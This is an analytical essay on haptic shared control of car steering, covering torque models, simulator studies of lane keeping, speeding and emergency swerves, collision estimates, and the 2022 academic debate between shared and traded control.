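In haptic shared control, the driver and a motor turn the same wheel. The driver steers for the whole trip, and so does not have to return to the task when something goes wrong. Some cars already have a mild form of this, sold as lane keeping assistance. *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation* (Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues, 2008) describes an early system in which the motor supplied about 80 percent of the force needed to keep the car on the road. The driver had to supply the rest, so the car would drift if the driver stopped steering.

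### How the wheel combines two commands

The machine first works out the steering angle it would choose if it were driving alone. One common method picks a point on the intended path a short distance ahead and calculates the angle that would take the car there. The motor then applies a torque proportional to the difference between that angle and the wheel's actual angle:

motor torque = K × (θ(machine) − θ).

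The motor therefore acts like a spring attached to the wheel. The stiffness K is the strength of that spring, measured in newton-metres per radian (a radian is about 57 degrees).

The driver's arms add their own torque. The road adds another, because the tyres pull the front wheels back towards straight ahead. If the arms also act like a spring, the wheel settles where all these torques cancel out:

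θ = (K × θ(machine) + D × θ(driver)) / (K + D + R),

where D is the stiffness of the driver's arms and R that of the road's pull. This is a weighted average of the two angles, reduced somewhat by the road. A stiffer motor gives the machine more say. Drivers can take back some authority by tensing their arms, or give it up by relaxing them, without switching anything on or off.

In *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020) used a weak motor setting of 5.96 newton-metres per radian and a strong one of 18.46, with 1.98 for the road. Suppose that, with these settings, the machine mistakenly follows the markings of an exit lane and sets a target wheel angle of 10 degrees to the right, while the driver wants to go straight on. The table shows where the wheel ends up for two invented values for the driver's arms.

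| Driver | Weak motor | Strong motor |
|---|---|---|
| Hands off | 7.5° right | 9.0° right |
| Relaxed hold (D = 6) | 4.3° right | 7.0° right |
| Tense hold (D = 20) | 2.1° right | 4.6° right |

To keep the wheel exactly straight, the driver has to apply 5.96 × 0.175 = 1.0 newton-metre against the weak motor and 3.2 newton-metres against the strong one. On a wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, that is a pull of about 5 or 17 newtons at the rim, roughly the force needed to hold up 0.5 or 1.7 kilograms. In a real car the machine also recalculates its angle as the car moves, so these figures show only the proportions.

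Even a relaxed hold on the wheel reduces the error from the weak motor from 7.5 to 4.3 degrees before the driver has noticed anything. But the same passive resistance weakens the machine's steering when that steering is correct.

Zwaan, Petermeijer and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control*, call the stiffness the "level of haptic authority". According to their summary of earlier work, high stiffness helps people drive more accurately but produces stronger opposing forces when the driver and the machine steer differently, and drivers like it less.

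### Better lane keeping, at a higher speed

Simulator studies have mostly found that drivers keep to their lane better with a guiding wheel. In *Sharing control with haptics*, Mulder, Abbink and Boer (2012) compared drivers steering alone, drivers steering with the motor, and the motor steering while drivers kept their hands off the wheel, all on a road with mild curves. According to de Winter and colleagues, cars stayed closest to the middle of the lane when driver and motor steered together.

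Abbink presents this as the whole being greater than the sum of its parts. The comparison favors shared control, though, because the motor was too weak to steer well by itself. In the example above, it turns the wheel only three quarters of the way without a driver's help. The study did not include a machine built to steer alone, which would not have this weakness.

Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015), in *Should drivers be operating within an automation-free bandwidth?*, compared a motor that guides the driver all the time with one that acts only when the car strays too far. Drivers without guidance were 23 centimetres from the lane centre on average, against 14 and 16 centimetres with two types of guidance. Both approaches prevented large errors. Continuous guidance led to more accurate driving and more satisfied drivers, but it also affected their steering after it was removed. Drivers'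 torque also varied more with continuous guidance, a sign that they were sometimes working against the motor.

Large errors matter most for safety, since a car 14 centimetres from the middle of a wide lane is hardly safer than one 23 centimetres away. If a motor that acts only near the lane edges also prevents large errors, much of the safety benefit may not require continuous sharing.

Guidance can also change how fast people drive. Most earlier experiments fixed the speed, so this effect could not appear. Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017), in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, let 24 people choose their own speed in a simulated car 1.8 metres wide. They drove 13.9 kilometres along a winding lane between cones, with 20 centimetres to spare on each side. Continuous guidance reduced their average distance from the lane centre from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres, but raised their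 speed from 105.7 to 113.3 km/h.

At the higher speed, a car needs about 15 percent more distance to stop. The drivers used some of the steering help to go faster, as the Munich taxi drivers may have done with their anti-lock brakes. It is hard to say whether they were less safe overall, because the simulator's cones did not brake or pull out as other cars can.

Melman and colleagues also tested two ways to prevent this speeding. In one, the guidance faded as the car went faster, until at 130 km/h the driver was steering alone. In the other, the motor acted only when the car was about to leave a safe band. Neither raised speed significantly, and drivers still kept to the lane better than without help. It therefore seems possible to design guidance that avoids this kind of speeding.

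The evidence for an accelerator pedal that pushes back is weaker. The Delft laboratory where Abbink works developed one that turns the signals used for adaptive cruise control into a force on the driver's foot. De Winter cites a 2008 study in which the time gap to the car ahead varied by 0.49 to 0.55 seconds with such a pedal and by 0.48 seconds without one. Abbink replies that the pedal reduces effort, increases the margin to the car ahead and helps drivers respond faster when the automation fails.

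### When driver and motor disagree

The motor becomes a nuisance when it follows a different plan from the driver's. In De Winter's example, the automation steers to overtake a lorry while the driver steers to stay behind it, so they push the wheel in opposite directions. Software can predict what the driver wants, but its predictions will sometimes be wrong.

Drivers of production cars already complain about this. In research cited by de Winter and colleagues, drivers trusted lane keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, and discomfort was one explanation. In *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems*, a paper on research by the Australasian car safety programme ANCAP, Deylen treats a high override force as a mark of poor user experience. Drivers who find the wheel annoying can switch the assistance off and lose its benefit.

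Conflicts also arise under traded control, but they end differently. In a test-track experiment by Petermeijer, Sakuma and others, summarised by de Winter and colleagues, the same steering software guided a car uncomfortably close past a parked one in both conditions. Under traded control, drivers took over, which switched the automation off. Under shared control, they could correct the car's path while the automation stayed on, but they had to hold the wheel against its push. Drivers preferred shared control in this situation. Using the same software makes the comparison useful, but a preference does not show which arrangement leads to fewer crashes.

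The software can also adapt to the driver's corrections. If a driver regularly pulls the car a little to the left when passing parked vehicles, the software can shift its intended path to match. This reduces conflicts, but the software has to distinguish sensible preferences from bad habits. Otherwise, a driver who always cuts corners would train the car to do the same.

A less obvious problem arises when the driver already holds the angle the system is steering toward. The motor then applies no torque, and the wheel feels much as it would with the system off. De Winter therefore argues that drivers cannot rely on feel to know whether the system is helping. Volvo's Pilot Assist, which he counts as haptic shared control, needs status lights to show this and warnings to keep drivers' hands on the wheel. The torque also conveys only what the system is doing at that moment, so it may not reveal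 a lane change planned for three seconds later.

### Failures while both are steering

Supporters of shared control often cite a simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues, who worked on H-Mode. Ten people drove a winding road with a 50 km/h speed limit, using a stick instead of a steering wheel. At the end of the last run, the automation failed in a curve. Five drivers had been using strong guidance, which still needed slight pressure on the stick, and all five stayed on the road, though some strayed briefly into the opposite lane. The other five had been using full automation, which allowed them to take their hands off the stick, and all of them left the road.

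If the type of automation made no difference, a split this complete would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. Still, the study is small, and Flemisch and colleagues call the data preliminary. The 2022 debate describes the failure as silent, but the original paper reports a warning sound. The drivers who left the road therefore did get a takeover request, but it came in a curve and gave them practically no time to respond, and their hands may have been in their laps. This result is little evidence of how an attentive Level 2 driver with both hands on the wheel would respond.

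De Winter makes the fair objection that a complete loss of steering at the worst possible place is very rare. The experiment did not test a more familiar problem, in which the car keeps steering well but fails to detect a stationary van.

A newer simulator study, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared shared and traded steering more directly. Its 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, wore a virtual reality headset and controlled only the steering. They drove at a fixed 50 km/h on a rural road with oncoming traffic, overtaking slower vehicles. After one manual drive, each participant made four drives with shared control and four with traded control. In all eight, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected the rider.

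Drivers reacted sooner under shared control than under traded control, by a large margin of 1.33 standard deviations. But the researchers defined a reaction differently in the two modes. They counted one under shared control as soon as driver and motor began to push in opposite directions, whereas under traded control they counted one only when the driver pushed with more than 0.2 newton-metres, enough to make the automation disengage. A driver who is only holding the wheel steady opposes the motor as soon as it starts to turn the wheel, so some of the fast reactions recorded under shared control may have come from drivers who had not yet noticed the motorcyclist.

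The smallest time to collision with the motorcyclist, which does not depend on this definition, was also longer under shared control, but only by 0.35 standard deviations. Shared control therefore probably did give drivers more margin, though much less than the reaction times suggest. Drivers also needed less force, with a lower peak torque than under traded control.

Participants also rated their control, safety and trust higher under shared control. These ratings are a poor guide to how well people performed, because across the whole experiment, drivers who reacted later tended to report more control.

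The study cannot show whether shared control prevents drivers from losing attention over time. Each drive lasted less than two minutes and contained a failure, and the instructions warned that the automation might cause collisions, so participants had little chance to become bored or to trust the car too much. The traded version also lacked the warnings found in real cars, and the researchers say that neither version represents the state of the art.

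### Emergency steering

Sharing the wheel can do harm when the automation can steer better than the driver. In the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, 48 people aged 20 to 30 drove a simulator at 60 km/h and could not brake. Occasionally a pedestrian, a deer or a vehicle came from the right and stopped in their lane, about one second ahead. The automation, otherwise off, then steered left around it.

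A third of the participants had a disconnected steering wheel, a third shared the wheel with the strong motor, and a third shared it with the weak one. All had heard that the automation would always help. In the last drive, the automation either did nothing when an obstacle appeared or swerved into oncoming traffic when there was no obstacle.

| Collisions when the automation | Driver disconnected | Strong motor | Weak motor |
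|---|---|---|---|
| Steered correctly | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
| Did nothing | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Swerved into traffic | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Startled drivers tend to resist a wheel that suddenly turns, and they often overpowered the weak motor. They hit 23 percent of the obstacles when the automation worked and 25 percent when it did nothing, so the weak motor may hardly have helped. The second figure, however, comes from only eight drivers, who had practised by then. With the strong motor, drivers avoided most obstacles but could not stop a wrong swerve. Several said they had recognised the mistake but found the wheel too hard to turn back in time. If the automation's target was 60 degrees of steering, holding the wheel straight would take 19 newton-metres, or about 100 newtons at the rim.

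De Winter's estimate of 10, 55 and 228 collisions comes from these results. If the automation steers correctly in a share r of 1,000 emergencies and into traffic in the rest, the number of collisions is

1,000 × [r × c + (1 − r) × w],

where c is the share of drivers who crash when the automation is right and w the share who crash when it is wrong. For the strong motor at 99 percent reliability, this gives 990 × 6/128 + 10 × 7/8 = 55. The table varies the reliability.

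| Automation correct in | Driver disconnected | Strong motor | Weak motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% of emergencies | 1 | 48 | 227 |
| 99% | 10 | 55 | 228 |
| 90% | 100 | 130 | 241 |
| 75% | 250 | 254 | 264 |
| 70% | 300 | 295 | 271 |

De Winter is right that disconnecting the driver leads to fewer collisions even when the automation is only 75 percent reliable, but the advantage is small and reverses below about 73 percent. Above 99 percent, nearly all the collisions that occur with the wheel connected come from drivers resisting correct steering, so the few trials in which the automation fails hardly affect the result.

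The calculation also leaves out false activations, although the wrong swerves in the experiment were of this kind, because they happened on a clear road. Suppose the automation handles every real emergency correctly, but also makes F false swerves into oncoming traffic for every 1,000 real emergencies. The number of collisions is then

- driver disconnected: F
- strong motor: 47 + 0.875 × F
- weak motor: 227 + 0.375 × F.

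Disconnecting the driver is best until F reaches about 360. A system could plausibly reach that figure, because a driver might meet such an emergency only a few times in a lifetime, while the automation could make a false swerve on any trip. With one false swerve into traffic per real emergency, there would be 1,000 collisions with the driver disconnected, 922 with the strong motor and 602 with the weak one. The choice therefore depends on how often the system makes false swerves, which the experiment could not measure.

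Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest a motor that is stiff when the automation's confidence is high and soft when it is low. This would help with a dirty camera or a confusing shadow, provided the software detects the problem. It would make matters worse when the automation is wrong but its confidence is high, because the wheel would be stiffest when the driver needed to correct the mistake.

These results are also weak evidence about shared control in everyday driving, because participants steered alone until the motor suddenly intervened and had no chance to get used to its push. The experiment is better evidence on how much authority to give a safety system that intervenes in the steering.

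### The debate of 2022

Abbink and De Winter argued about shared and traded control in front of students for ten years before they published the debate with Petermeijer as moderator. Abbink's case for sharing depends on these premises:

1. Cars will continue to need human help in situations that they cannot always recognise in advance.
2. Overreliance, lost awareness and fading skill come from trading control, not from automation as such.
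3. A driver who steers together with the machine stays involved and learns its limits by feel.
4. The conflicts and other side effects are small or solvable.

Therefore, as long as drivers are responsible for what the car does, they should share control with it.

De Winter answers the first premise by pointing to Waymo's driverless cars and Mercedes's Level 3 system, Drive Pilot. Waymo now runs thousands of cars without drivers, but Mercedes has since withdrawn Drive Pilot. Abbink's conclusion does not depend on who is right, because it covers only cars whose drivers remain responsible. He agrees that traded control is better once a manufacturer takes responsibility for the driving.

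The second premise is too strong. Melman and colleagues found that drivers with a guiding wheel drove faster, and Abbink accepts that shared control changes behaviour in this way. De Winter adds that drivers may lose skill. He cites research in which physically guiding people's movements did not help them learn and sometimes hindered them. These findings could matter for new drivers who learn on such a wheel. They are weaker evidence about people who already drive well, and nobody has followed those drivers for long enough to find out whether they lose skill. De Winter also suggests that changing between cars with different steering could erode skill more than traded control does, but this is as speculative as the view he criticises.

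Petermeijer considers the third premise plausible but poorly supported. On the fourth, he points out that Abbink overlooks how annoying an imperfect machine is when it mistakenly pushes against the driver's hands.

De Winter argues that machines already keep lanes and distances more accurately than people, so a human in the loop mostly adds errors. The gains from guidance over manual driving are small, and researchers found them in tasks that machines do best alone. He also blames most crashes on human error. Petermeijer calls this last claim a fallacy because the law makes drivers responsible for controlling the car, so a car that works as designed cannot be blamed.

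De Winter's argument has another gap. He compares a person and a machine steering together with a machine steering alone, but a Level 2 car also has a person in it, whose job is to catch the machine's mistakes. He replies that serious failures are rare and that engineers remove their causes after each investigation. That should improve the car over time, but it does not make the driver better at noticing the failures that remain, and their rarity may make drivers worse at it. His argument is much stronger for cars that need no supervisor.

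### Does complexity decide?

Petermeijer proposes that the choice between traded and shared control should depend on how complex the surroundings are. Traded control works best on simple roads, where the machine performs well and can predict its limits, so it can prompt the driver to take over early. In moderately complex traffic, the machine makes mistakes it cannot predict, and shared control works better because a driver who is already steering can correct them at once. In a crowded city centre, manual driving may be necessary. People driving without automation do worst at both extremes, because they get drowsy on empty roads and overloaded in dense traffic.

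He presents this as a hypothesis, and the curves in his diagram are not based on measurements. The curves would also shift as automation improves, making traded control suitable for more roads.

The San Antonio crash counts against the proposal, because it happened on a lit, nearly empty motorway, about as simple as real surroundings get. Traded control failed there because the car did not detect that the stopped Honda was something it could not handle. How well a car can detect situations it cannot handle seems to matter more than how complex the road looks.

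Petermeijer's text partly allows for this. He recommends traded control in structured surroundings only with proper safeguards, such as a car that can bring itself to safety. Where the system's limits are poorly defined, he recommends shared control. By that standard, traded control is reasonable in a Level 3 car that gives ten seconds' notice and can stop by itself, but not in a Level 2 car that may fail to detect a stationary vehicle and give no warning, even on an empty motorway.

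His proposal also leaves the driver with handovers. A trip from a motorway through a suburb into a city centre would go from traded control to shared control to manual driving. Each change gives the driver a different task, and the driver may be mistaken about which task is current. These changes would be safer than emergency takeovers if the car announced them well before they happen, for example ahead of a motorway exit.

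### Hands on the wheel and mind on the road

The case for shared control depends most on whether steering keeps drivers attentive. On the Volvo test track, drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed no less often than those who did not. But that car steered itself, and the drivers only had to rest their hands on the wheel. Under shared control, drivers have to help steer, and the car drifts if they stop.

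How much work the driver does depends on how stiffly the motor holds the wheel. With a strong motor, the driver can hold the wheel loosely and let the machine do almost everything, which is close to Level 2 with hands on the wheel. A weak motor keeps the driver busy but helps less. No setting lets the driver rest as much as under full automation while staying as involved as in manual driving.

Steering also demands little conscious thought from an experienced driver. People daydream while driving ordinary cars, and Petermeijer warns that long use of shared control could leave drivers holding the wheel without paying attention. Such drivers may still correct a wrong turn of the wheel quickly, since the force acts directly on their hands, but noticing a van ahead requires attention to the road.

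The van example also shows why sharing the steering is not enough. If adaptive cruise control handles the speed, the driver may still wait for the car to brake. With a pedal that pushes back, the driver controls the speed throughout and so has less reason to expect the car to slow down by itself. The pedal could still mislead a driver who relies on its push as a warning, because it would stay soft if the sensors missed the van.

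Researchers could test this by having people drive for an hour without incident, under shared control, traded control or by hand, and then revealing a stationary vehicle that the automation has missed. De Winter and colleagues ask for comparisons that use the same software in each arrangement. If 28 percent of drivers crashed under traded control, as on the Volvo test track, and sharing control halved that figure, the experiment would need about 130 drivers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The largest group in any of the failure experiments described here had 24.
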